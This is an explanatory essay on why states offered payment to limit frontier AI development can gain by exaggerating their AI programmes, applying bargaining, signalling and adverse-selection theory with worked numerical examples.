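# Exaggerating national AI programmes to raise the price of restraint

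## What would a state be paid for if it agreed to hold back on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Some researchers want states to limit that work by international agreement, and often propose rewarding states that accept a limit. Restraint is the limit, ranging from a cap on the size of a state's projects to giving up frontier development altogether. Compensation is what the state gets in return, such as money, access to technology or a security guarantee. The payer is the state or group of states that provides it.

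A state that offers to hold back on frontier AI in return for payment can gain by exaggerating its AI programme. It knows far more about the programme than the payer does, and it can expect a higher price if the payer thinks the programme is formidable. There is no known deal of this kind over AI, so the evidence comes from theory, from other fields where governments have paid for restraint, and from what outsiders can observe of AI programmes today.

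### What frontier AI development needs

Developers train a frontier model by running a vast number of calculations over a large body of data until the model produces useful output. The calculations run in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100. This processing power is called compute, and researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for its predecessor GPT-2, and thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A data centre for a run of that size would hold tens of millions of H100-class chips, draw about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

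Few companies can supply the hardware. Belfield counted only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export controls. This concentration is a large part of why people think an agreement could work.

A programme also needs data, skilled engineers and researchers, and good algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into a capable model. Algorithms keep improving, so the same amount of computing power yields a better model each year. A state with modest hardware can therefore hope to match today's leading models later, and it can say so in a negotiation.

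At the start of 2025, the states at the AI frontier were mainly the United States and China, and companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also trying to reach it, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

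### Why limit it, and why pay

The most detailed case for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans pursue the goals their makers intend. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. A reader who finds that figure too high might still want a limit for other reasons the paper lists, such as mass unemployment, the misuse of powerful systems to make biological weapons, or weaker nuclear deterrence.

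A limit that binds only some states does not hold for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next contender might arrive in a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to include states with smaller programmes, which would be giving up a possible source of growth and military strength to reduce a danger they may not believe in. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to join anyway, once they understand the risks and face combined pressure from the United States and China. Compensation would then be a minor expense, but if that expectation is wrong, the reluctant states could demand payment for their restraint.

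### What a payer could offer

Research on a related subject, international benefit sharing, provides a list of possible payments. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up access to AI's economic and social benefits across borders. They find three motives behind calls for it: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country shaping AI for itself instead of depending on foreign systems), and the geopolitical interests of the leading AI states.

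Compensation for restraint falls under the geopolitical motive for sharing AI benefits. A leading state could make access to benefits depend on compliance with safety rules. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, raise the possibility that it could also try to ease a race by reducing what states lose by coming second. The self-determination motive works against such a deal, because a government that wants its own AI industry would be giving up what it wants in exchange for compensation.

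The GovAI catalogue has three kinds of benefit, and they differ a good deal as payment for restraint.

- Development resources include chips, subsidised cloud computing, training for engineers, data and knowledge of training methods. These are inputs to the activity that the payer wants to limit. Clare and colleagues warn that sharing them could spread powerful technology with military uses, so a payer would have to watch what the recipient did with them.
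- Access means the use of advanced systems built elsewhere, through lower prices or export credit, for instance. Clare and colleagues think this relatively tractable, given safeguards against misuse. Its value as a reward depends on what the recipient could get without any agreement, and that is already a lot: users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and prices for advanced models are falling. A recipient also has to reckon with the payer cutting it off later.
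- Financial proceeds could come from company profits, tax revenue or a global fund that holds shares in AI firms. Money leaves the recipient free to choose how to use it. It is hard to organise, though, and does little for a government whose complaint is that it has no say in the technology.

Under the MIRI draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a run of that size would be banned. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-class chips together outside a monitored facility (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025), and the coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues name security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as inducements to join, with economic sanctions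 where those fail.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. The reward for certification would be access to the most advanced chips, which only certified countries could import. A participating state gives up secrecy and freedom from oversight more than it gives up development, so the scheme only loosely fits the idea of payment for restraint. It also assumes, as Belfield openly states, that compute will keep driving AI progress. If developers learned to do without large concentrations of chips, access to them would be a weaker reward.

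Finke asks how a cap on training compute, signed by the NATO states and China, should end. On the pessimistic assumption that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage the violator's reputation. A right to withdraw makes joining easier, and Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Restraint that can lapse in four months is worth less than a permanent commitment, and paying for it in instalments would make more sense than paying a lump sum.

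In the schemes of Belfield and of Scher and colleagues, a state earns the inducement by meeting the conditions, regardless of what it says it could have built. A state gains from exaggerating its AI programme when compensation rises with what it appears to be giving up. A payer that bargains with states one at a time will find it hard to avoid compensating them on that basis, because a serious contender will turn down an offer that a bystander would accept.

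### Where the talks stand

Governments are a long way from any of this. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's replacement for "artificial intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and Beijing's has nearly the same content but keeps the word "AI". Yet the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

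Specialists expected little more than a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI accidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. A state in that position would want a lot in return for stopping.

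In November, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped for a shared channel for risk warnings and an exchange of norms for testing large models, as reported in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). After the meeting, on 19 November, he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a new position for a president who had resisted regulation. There were no details of what these would be or when they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA reported that Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form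 of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle the technology. The two governments had set their next formal AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place or what resulted.

None of the announced measures involves one side paying the other to build less. Compute matters in the relationship mostly because Washington withholds it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, while Nvidia's less advanced H200 stayed on sale under licence. Those licences are export policy, and the announcements do not tie them to a Chinese promise to limit AI development. No other state is known to have received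 compensation for restraint in AI.

### What a state can overstate

A state offered payment for restraint would have private information, meaning facts about its own capability, intentions or costs that the payer does not have. Such facts are hard for outsiders to establish even about a well-studied country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A count of the chips that China openly buys for use at home would miss both.

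Imagine two states that look alike from outside. One has a strong AI programme and would lose 10 by giving it up, in whatever unit the two sides bargain in. The other has a weak programme and would lose 2. Economists call these two possibilities types, where a type is the set of private facts that distinguishes one possible state from another. A state's reservation price is the least compensation for which it would accept restraint, so here the reservation prices are 10 and 2. A payer who knew each state's type could offer each its reservation price, or a little more. Without that knowledge, the payer may have to rely on what the state says, and a weak state that passes for a strong one collects 10 for restraint it would have accepted for 2.

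The 10 and the 2 measure the cost to the state. The payer's benefit is the danger removed, which depends on how far the programme would have gone and whether the state would have pursued it. A state can therefore overstate its capability, its intent or its costs, and each overstatement affects the price differently.

A government can overstate its AI capability, for example by counting chips on order as installed or presenting a lightly modified foreign model as its own work. It can also overstate its intent to use that capability. A rich country with cheap electricity may be able to build a large training cluster but have no plan to, in which case its promise to abstain removes no danger. If the true chance that a country would go ahead is 10% and it persuades the payer that the chance is 80%, the payer thinks it is buying eight times as much risk reduction as it is.

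Exaggerating the costs of stopping raises the price of restraint without changing the danger the programme poses. A state with a real programme and a real plan can still claim that stopping would ruin its technology industry, when its firms could rent foreign systems and do almost as well. States with strong programmes can make such claims too, so a payer could overpay even if it had measured capability perfectly.

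Exaggeration, or bluffing, here means claiming more capability or intent than one has. Other kinds of behaviour resemble it but call for different remedies. A state may build data centres it would not otherwise want so that it can trade them away. An inspector would confirm its claims about them, and the harm is the extra building that the prospect of payment caused. A state may also accept restraint but keep its engineers employed and its chips working so that it can restart quickly. Finke describes a version of this, in which developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse use the waiting time to prepare. Unlike a bluffer, such a state has reason to understate what it has.

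Honest overconfidence is especially hard to tell from a bluff. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, as Scher and colleagues concede, and a government may sincerely believe that its programme is two years from the frontier when it is ten. The payer loses the same amount whether the government is mistaken or lying. A penalty for false statements might deter a bluffer, but it would have little effect on a minister who believes the figures.

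## Why can a state's own account of its AI programme not be taken at its word?

A payer can't learn how strong a state's AI programme is just by asking, and the standard explanation for this comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible leaders fight when a negotiated settlement would leave both sides better off. He answered that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't, and has good reason to misstate them.

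### Fearon's argument about war

War takes lives and money, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start to whatever terms the war ends on. Fearon put this into a simple model. Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and x is A's share, from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize.

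A can therefore expect p − a from fighting, and prefers any settlement that gives it more. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it prefers any settlement in which A's share is below p + b. Both sides prefer any x between p − a and p + b to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it exists whenever fighting is costly.

In his numerical example, two players have $100 to divide. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each player more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

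The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy risking defeat and that they can divide the prize. If the prize is hard to divide, one side can pay the other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Compensation for restraint in AI would be a similar kind of payment.

States can still fail to settle within the bargaining range if they disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would hold out for at least $80. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate of their chances, so the disagreement has to come from private information about weapons, plans or willingness to fight. But private information alone cannot explain war, because both sides could avoid one by sharing what they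 know. Each side's wish for a bigger share stops them, because the state that looks stronger or more determined tends to get one.

Fearon shows that talk does not solve this. In his model, A makes a demand, and B either gives in or fights. Only B knows how costly it would find a war. A bigger demand gets A more if B gives in, but makes a fight more likely. Unless A's own costs are high, its best demand carries some risk of war. Fearon then lets B make any announcement it likes before A decides. As long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change. If some announcement led A to demand less, B would make it however costly it found war, even if it would never fight, so A would learn nothing from it.

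When a state has a reason to exaggerate, its true statements are doubted along with its false ones. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia, and Russia did go to war. But German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it meant it, and their secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Japan had a similar difficulty in 1904 in showing how strong it was. Its chief of staff put the chance of beating Russia at about even, while Russian leaders thought their own victory almost certain, and Japan could not correct them by announcing that its army was good.

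There is better historical evidence that leaders misjudge an opponent's willingness to fight than that they misjudge its military strength. Fearon writes that leaders in a crisis often revise their view of how determined an opponent is, but he knew of no clear instance in which an opponent's firm stand led them to revise their estimate of their own chances of winning. He adds that bargains can also fail because states may be unable to commit to keeping them. That problem would affect an AI agreement too, but it arises even when neither side has anything to hide.

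### From war to payment for restraint

When a state negotiates payment for restraining its AI programme, the programme continues if the talks fail. The bargaining range runs from the state's reservation price, the lowest payment it would accept, up to what its restraint is worth to the payer.

The two look-alike states again have reservation prices of 10 and 2. Suppose restraint is worth 16 to the payer in the strong case, because it removes a serious contender, and 3 in the weak case. These numbers are invented for illustration.

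| | Strong programme | Weak programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the state of giving it up | 10 | 2 |
| Value of restraint to the payer | 16 | 3 |
| Prices that both sides would accept | 10 to 16 | 2 to 3 |
| Combined gain from a deal | 6 | 1 |

So a deal is worth making with either state. If the payer offers only the reservation price, a state with a weak programme gains 8 by passing for a strong one and nothing by being honest.

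A more generous payer does not remove the temptation to bluff. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the price is 13 for a strong programme and 2.5 for a weak one. A state with a weak programme now gains 0.5 if it is honest, but 11 if it bluffs successfully.

A bluffing state also has much less to fear from failure than in Fearon's case, where it may end up losing a war. A weak-programme state whose bluff fails keeps its programme and misses a deal that would have brought it 0.5. On these numbers, bluffing is worthwhile if it succeeds more than about one time in twenty. The payer has more to fear from a breakdown, since failed talks with a strong-programme state leave a dangerous programme running.

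A payer for AI restraint is also in a worse position than A in Fearon's model, because it doesn't know what the restraint is worth. A doesn't know how costly B would find a war, but it does know the value of the territory. If the payer gives 10 and the programme turns out to be weak, it has spent 10 on restraint worth 3. Whether it should offer 10 depends on how likely it thinks the programme is to be strong.

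### Claims that cost nothing

Game theorists call statements that are free to make and bind nobody "cheap talk". A government's description of its own AI programme is cheap talk if whoever is paying for its restraint cannot check the description.

Suppose the payer offers 10 to any state that says its programme is strong and 2 to any state that says its programme is weak. A state with a strong programme will say "strong", because 2 would not cover its costs. A state with a weak programme will also say "strong", because it then receives 8 more than it would for telling the truth. If the payer thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a strong programme, it should still think so afterwards. Adding detail does not help much, because a state with a weak programme can commission an impressive plan for a training cluster as easily as a state with a strong one.

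Once the payer understands this, it stops paying for claims. A state with a strong programme is then in the same position as Japan in 1904, because it has told the truth but cannot get the payer to believe it.

Fearon allows an exception when states deal with each other often enough, in similar enough circumstances, to build a reputation for honesty. That seems a weak protection here, because a state may sell its AI programme only once, and a government that expects a single large payment has little reason to protect its reputation for future deals. It would have somewhat more to lose if it were paid in instalments.

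*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) separates how much a state wants from how badly it wants it, and argues that states in a bargain may exaggerate both. A state that pretends to want more than it does can get the other side to concede more of the part it really cares about. For example, a government might insist on its right to train frontier models, then give way after long resistance in return for the subsidised cloud computing it wanted from the start. Or it might describe a modest research effort as vital to national survival. In either case, the other side would credit it with a sacrifice it had not made.

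### What could make a claim credible

In Fearon's account, a signal is informative only if sending it has drawbacks serious enough that a less capable or less determined state might not want to bluff. Mobilising troops can meet this condition because it raises the risk of war, which a determined state fears less than a bluffer does.

Payment for restraint makes the test harder to pass. Under the even split, the payer gives 13 to a state it believes to be strong. The strong-programme state gives up something worth 10, so it gains only 3 from being believed. The weak-programme state gains 11, which is 10.5 more than it would get by being honest. A signal can separate them only if it costs the strong-programme state less than 3 and the weak-programme state more than 10.5, so an action that costs both the same cannot work. For example, a showpiece data centre with a net cost of 5 to either state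 would be worth building for the weak-programme state but not for the strong-programme one.

The payer therefore needs evidence that a strong programme can produce easily and a weak one only with great difficulty. One possibility is for the state to train a model close to the frontier and let outsiders test it. A strong programme may already have such a model, while a weak one would have to build most of a strong programme to get it. The model would be good evidence of what the state can do now, but much weaker evidence of what it intends.

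Public commitments are the other familiar remedy. The idea that a state can make itself believed by tying its own hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands, where a leader makes a public promise and will suffer politically at home for breaking it, from sinking costs, where the leader spends money up front. Yoder points out that such a promise does an honest state no harm in a crisis, since the state intends to keep its word. Determined states should therefore make the largest commitments they can, and a half-hearted one suggests weakness.

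This logic does not apply neatly to AI restraint, because a state that accepts payment has to abandon what it promised to do. Suppose a government vows to build a frontier model by 2030, and its leaders would lose 4 by breaking the vow. The reservation price of a strong programme rises from 10 to 14, and the bargaining range shrinks to between 14 and 16. A state with a weak programme can make the same vow, pose as strong, collect 14, and still gain 8 after subtracting its losses from the broken vow and the abandoned programme. The vow therefore raises the price of a deal without helping the payer distinguish a strong programme from a weak one.

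A government could get round this by promising to build the model unless it receives acceptable compensation, since it could then take the money without breaking its word. If the talks failed, a state with a weak programme would publicly miss its target, and fear of that might deter it from exaggerating. How much it feared this would depend on how likely the talks were to fail, and on whether its voters and allies could tell a frontier model from a decent copy.

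In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argues that sunk costs and tied hands are only two of four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. The other two are instalment costs, which fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad, and reducible costs, which come up front but can be recovered if the sender carries out its threat. In Quek's experiments, high-cost signals of all four kinds made a sender more credible, while low-cost signals made no difference unless the cost was reducible.

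A data centre is a reducible cost if the state uses it to build a frontier model, which can earn back some of the money. A state that sells its restraint never builds the model, so the data centre is a sunk cost unless the state can resell the chips or rent them out for permitted work. The state will want the payer to cover that sunk cost.

A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, applies the same four categories to AI. Its examples include public promises to test models, spending on test facilities, accounting for the chips in data centres and investment in models whose workings people can interpret. Most of these would show that a government or company is careful, but a state that wants to be paid for restraint has to show that it is formidable. Of these examples, only the chip accounts would help much with that. CSET also notes that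 private firms lead much of the innovation in AI and may have interests at odds with those of their home governments, so even a sincere minister may not know what the country's companies would do without a deal.

### Trager's case for costless diplomacy

Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that Fearon's result, which seems to leave little for diplomats to do, goes too far. In 1876 Russia privately asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It moved no troops and made no public promise, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

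Trager's explanation is that giving the answer was risky. An offended Russia might have allied with France, Germany's chief rival. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have taken that chance, so the Russians could learn something from Germany's answer.

In earlier models, the target of a threat could only give way or stand firm. In Trager's model, it can also prepare for a conflict, for instance by arming or finding allies, and then attack. A state that overstates its determination may then suffer because the other side believes it. Trager compares this with a job interview. An applicant for a well-paid job will exaggerate if the only alternative is a badly paid one. But if the well-paid job is flying an aeroplane and the other is serving drinks on it, the employer can give some weight to what applicants say about their flying experience, because an unqualified pilot may die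 in a crash.

In one version of the model, the target initially sees a 14% chance that the other state would fight. That estimate rises to 31% after a threat and falls to zero if no threat comes. A threat makes the target back down 66% of the time. These figures depend on the values Trager chose, and even in this version more than two thirds of threats come from states that would not fight an unprepared opponent that stood firm. The mechanism also works only if the risk of a breach in relations is significant but not nearly certain. If the target cannot react effectively, every state makes threats and the target learns nothing from them. If a breach is almost certain to follow a threat, determined states keep quiet and hope to catch the target unprepared.

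The first difficulty in applying Trager's mechanism to AI is that a payer who believes a claim of strength responds by paying, which is what the bluffer wants. For the mechanism to work, the claim must also carry some danger for the state making it. For example, the payer might decide that it is facing a rival and cut off chips and cloud services. Yoder's analysis suggests that a state has reason to play down its ambitions only if the other side can protect itself by doing something that hurts that state. Washington can do this to a country that depends on American chips. A payer that cannot do this should expect inflated claims.

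Even a real risk of a breach may deter a state with a strong programme from saying so, while a state with a weak one still bluffs. Suppose that one claim of strength in five leads to a breach instead of a deal, and that either type of state loses 20 in a breach. With the price at 13, the strong-programme state has an expected gain of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6, so it stays silent. The weak-programme state expects 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, so it bluffs. The risk deters the bluffer but not the honest state only if a breach would hurt the weak-programme state far more. That is possible where a weak programme runs entirely on rented foreign computers and a strong one has its own supply of chips, but many serious programmes also depend on imports.

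A breach that follows exposure is more promising, because it punishes only states that have overclaimed. This is closer to the older idea that states protect their reputation for honesty, which Trager treats as a separate mechanism. How strongly such a breach deters bluffing depends on the chance of exposure. If the payer catches one bluff in five before paying, the weak-programme state must stand to lose more than 41 from the breach to stay honest, over twenty times what its programme is worth to it. If the payer catches half of them, a loss of just over 10 is enough.

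## What happens to the offers once the payer expects exaggeration?

A payer that expects some claims to be false can still make offers if it works out how many false claims it can afford. Suppose ten states each say they have a strong AI programme. The payer knows that six do and four have weak ones, but it can't tell which are which. As before, giving up a strong programme costs a state 10 and is worth 16 to the payer, while giving up a weak one costs 2 and is worth 3. Assume for now that the payer makes every state the same offer rather than giving them a choice of deals.

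Only two offers make sense, 10 and 2. An offer of 5 or 8 would attract only the weak states and pay them more than they need.

If the payer offers each state 10, all ten accept. It spends 100 and gets restraint worth 6 × 16 + 4 × 3 = 108, a gain of 8. If it offers 2, only the four weak states accept, and it spends 8 on restraint worth 12, a gain of 4. So it offers 10. A payer that knew each state's type would pay each one its reservation price and gain 40.

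Then an eleventh state makes the same claim, and the payer learns that there are now five weak programmes among the eleven.

| Payer's net gain | Six strong, four weak | Six strong, five weak |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 10 to everyone | 108 − 100 = 8 | 111 − 110 = 1 |
| Offer 2 to everyone | 12 − 8 = 4 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Pay each its reservation price, types known | 40 | 41 |

Once one more weak state asks for money, the payer does better with the low offer. It switches, and all six strong programmes continue. With these numbers, the payer offers 10 only when there are fewer than three weak claimants for every four strong ones.

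### Overpayment and lost deals

With four weak states, the payer gives each of them 8 more than that state would have accepted. The total overpayment of 32 is the whole difference between the 40 the payer could have gained and the 8 it does gain. All ten programmes stop, so the overpayment is a transfer from the payer to the states that bluffed.

The lost deals do more damage. Each agreement with a strong-programme state would have produced a combined gain of 6, so the switch to the low offer destroys a total of 36, which nobody else receives. Even the bluffers lose, because an offer of 2 only covers their costs. But no weak state would have done better by being honest, since it would have earned 2 at most.

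How soon a payer gives up on stopping the strong programmes depends on how dangerous it thinks they are. If stopping one were worth 30 instead of 16, the payer would keep offering 10 until it faced fifteen weak claimants alongside the six strong ones. A government that shares MIRI's fears about human survival would therefore overpay heavily before it gave up on stopping a strong programme, while one that sees AI mainly as an economic contest would give up much sooner.

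The logic comes from the economist George Akerlof. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know which cars are bad and buyers do not. Good and bad cars have to sell at the same price, which is too low for the owner of a good car. Good cars therefore stay off the market, and buyers get mostly bad ones. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract mainly those whose acceptance is worth least to whoever makes it. The term comes from insurance, where the people keenest to buy a policy are often those who expect to claim on it.

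Akerlof also describes a harsher case, in which car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much. At a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. At any other price, the average car on offer is still worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

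AI programmes also come in many strengths. If they ranged evenly from negligible to formidable, and the payer valued stopping each one at one and a half times what stopping would cost the state, every single-price offer would lose money. The payer would have to value restraint at more than twice its cost for any offer to make a profit. In the ten-state example, the ratios of value to cost are only 1.5 and 1.6, but a deal is still possible because most of the claimants have strong programmes and none have middling ones.

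The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), its background paper for the prize, gives the condition for the two-grade case. Sellers of the good grade leave when they value their goods at more than the average item is worth to a buyer. The average claimant's restraint is worth 10.8 to the payer with ten states, about 10.1 with eleven, and 9.5 with twelve. If several payers competed, strong-programme states would therefore stay until a sixth weak claimant appeared. A single payer drops them one claimant earlier, because it compares the high offer with a low one rather than with no offer. Competition between payers seems unlikely here, since each benefits from restraint that another has bought.

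Akerlof counted two costs of dishonesty, the amount by which buyers are cheated and the honest trade that dishonest sellers drive out, and he thought the second was the major one. A government that audited a compensation scheme only for overpayment would miss the strong programmes that never joined.

### Claimants who come for the money

More states with weak programmes will claim payment if claiming pays. Akerlof noted that Indian housewives had to pick stones out of rice from the local bazaar because someone had deliberately added stones that matched the grains in colour and shape. If the payer cannot distinguish real programmes from imitations, states have a similar reason to produce imitations.

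A state with no AI programme gives up nothing by agreeing to restraint, and its restraint is worth nothing to the payer. If just one such state joins the original ten and successfully asks for the high offer of 10, the payer's gain of 8 becomes a loss of 2. Far more states lack a frontier programme than have one.

Even a payer that deals with states one at a time has to think about who will come next. If it pays 10 to a state with a strong programme, it gains 6. If news of the payment brings in one weak-programme state that also gets 10, the payer loses 7 on the second deal and ends up 1 worse off than if it had made neither. It may therefore turn down an honest state with a dangerous programme to avoid encouraging others.

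*Goliath's Curse*, a study of why strong states' threats against weak ones often fail, builds a similar concern into a bargaining model. A government that gives in to one demand damages its reputation and invites more demands, so it may resist even when giving in would leave it better off this time. The study argues that a challenger who recognises this can compensate with a smaller demand or a side payment. A state selling AI restraint could likewise ask for less than its programme is worth to the payer, though a state with a strong programme can't ask for less than 10.

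### Can a bluff pay when everyone understands the game?

In the ten-state example the payer knows exactly how many claims are false, and it pays the bluffers anyway because it cannot otherwise reach the strong programmes. The programmes, however, are simply there at the start. A state could also decide whether to build anything, knowing that the payer will try to guess what it decided. Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, analysed that situation for a powerful government facing a state that may want nuclear weapons. In their model, events happen in this order:

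1. Chance makes the state either "motivated", meaning that it values having nuclear weapons, or "normal", meaning that it gets nothing from them in peacetime. The payer knows only the probability that it is motivated.
2. The state decides whether to build weapons, which costs money and always succeeds.
3. The payer, which can see neither the state's type nor whether it has built, attacks or makes an offer in return for verified disarmament. The offer can be zero.
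4. If there is an offer, the state accepts or rejects it.

An attack hurts the payer more, and the state less, if the state is armed. If a motivated state keeps its weapons, the payer suffers a loss that Benson and Wen call its worry. It has no such worry about a normal state's weapons. A motivated state that has built weapons won't sell them for less than they are worth to it, and a state that has built none will accept any offer.

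Benson and Wen look for equilibria, combinations of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. They start with pure strategies, where each side does one definite thing. There are three possible outcomes: both types build and the payer attacks, neither builds and the payer leaves the state alone, or only the motivated type builds and the payer tolerates it. The payer makes no offer above zero in any of them.

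If the payer were certain to offer enough to buy out a motivated state, a state that had built nothing could take the same money and save the cost of building, so neither type would build. But a payer that knows there are no weapons would offer nothing for their removal. Building weapons for certain in order to sell them is therefore not a stable plan in this model, and neither is claiming to have built them when the payer can work out that nobody would have.

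Payment becomes possible when the state is unpredictable. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses between actions at random, with set probabilities. Benson and Wen interpret this to mean that the payer is unsure whether the state has built and assigns some probability to each possibility, so the state's leaders do not need to actually choose at random.

In the equilibrium with offers, both types of state sometimes build, while the payer sometimes attacks and sometimes pays the full price of a motivated state's weapons. This requires v, the value of the weapons to a motivated state, to meet two conditions. It must be no greater than p × w, where p is the chance that the state is motivated and w is the payer's worry, or the payer would rather live with the risk. It must also lie between the cost of attacking an unarmed state and the cost of attacking an armed one. If v is above that range, attacking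 is always cheaper than paying.

Benson and Wen illustrate this with attack costs of 0.3 and 0.1 and an even chance that the state is motivated, on a scale where the payer starts with 1. Suppose also that v is 0.2 and w is 1, and that each type builds half the time. The payer then loses 0.2 on average if it attacks, the same as if it pays. It loses 0.25 on average if it does nothing, because there is a one-in-four chance that the state is both motivated and armed. The payer is therefore willing to attack or pay, but not to do nothing.

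The probability that the payer attacks must equal the state's cost of building weapons divided by the benefit of having them in a war. Otherwise, the state would always build or never build. If building costs 0.15 and the wartime benefit is 0.6, the payer attacks one time in four and pays 0.2 the other three times.

A payer that understands exactly what is going on can still pay a normal state that has built nothing as if it were motivated and armed. That state also runs a one-in-four risk of an attack. If it would lose more than 0.6 from an attack, it would be better off on average if the payer had never taken an interest in it. The result also requires both sides to choose between their options in just the right proportions, though each is indifferent between them and has no positive reason to do so.

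Benson and Wen think the conditions fit American policy in the 1990s. The United States apparently offered India nothing to give up its weapons option. India wanted that option badly, so Washington would have had to offer a lot for it, and Washington was not very worried about it. North Korea was their example of a state that received offers, though by 2012 they thought it might really have been motivated.

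### What inspection changes

Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, asked whether a state gains by hiding its weapons programme from the payer. They compared the original model with one in which the payer can see whether the state has built weapons, but still not how much it wants them. They found that in every case where a state might be paid with a hidden programme, it is certain to be paid if the payer can inspect the programme.

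With the same numbers, both types build under inspection, and the payer gives either of them 0.2. It does so because it would lose 0.3 by attacking an armed state and 0.5 by doing nothing, which is the worry of 1 multiplied by the even chance that the state is motivated. The state spends 0.15 on the weapons it gives up, so it is left with 0.05. That is more than the state can expect from ambiguity if it would lose over 0.4 in an attack.

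Inspection can also lead a payer to pay when it would otherwise offer nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the state is motivated and the payer's worry is 0.6. The expected danger is 0.18, less than the price of 0.2, so without inspection the payer keeps its money. With inspection, the payer may see that the state has built. Because motivated states are more likely to build, the payer then raises its estimate of the danger and may pay. Benson and Wen say the payer is more willing to pay because it is less likely to waste its money.

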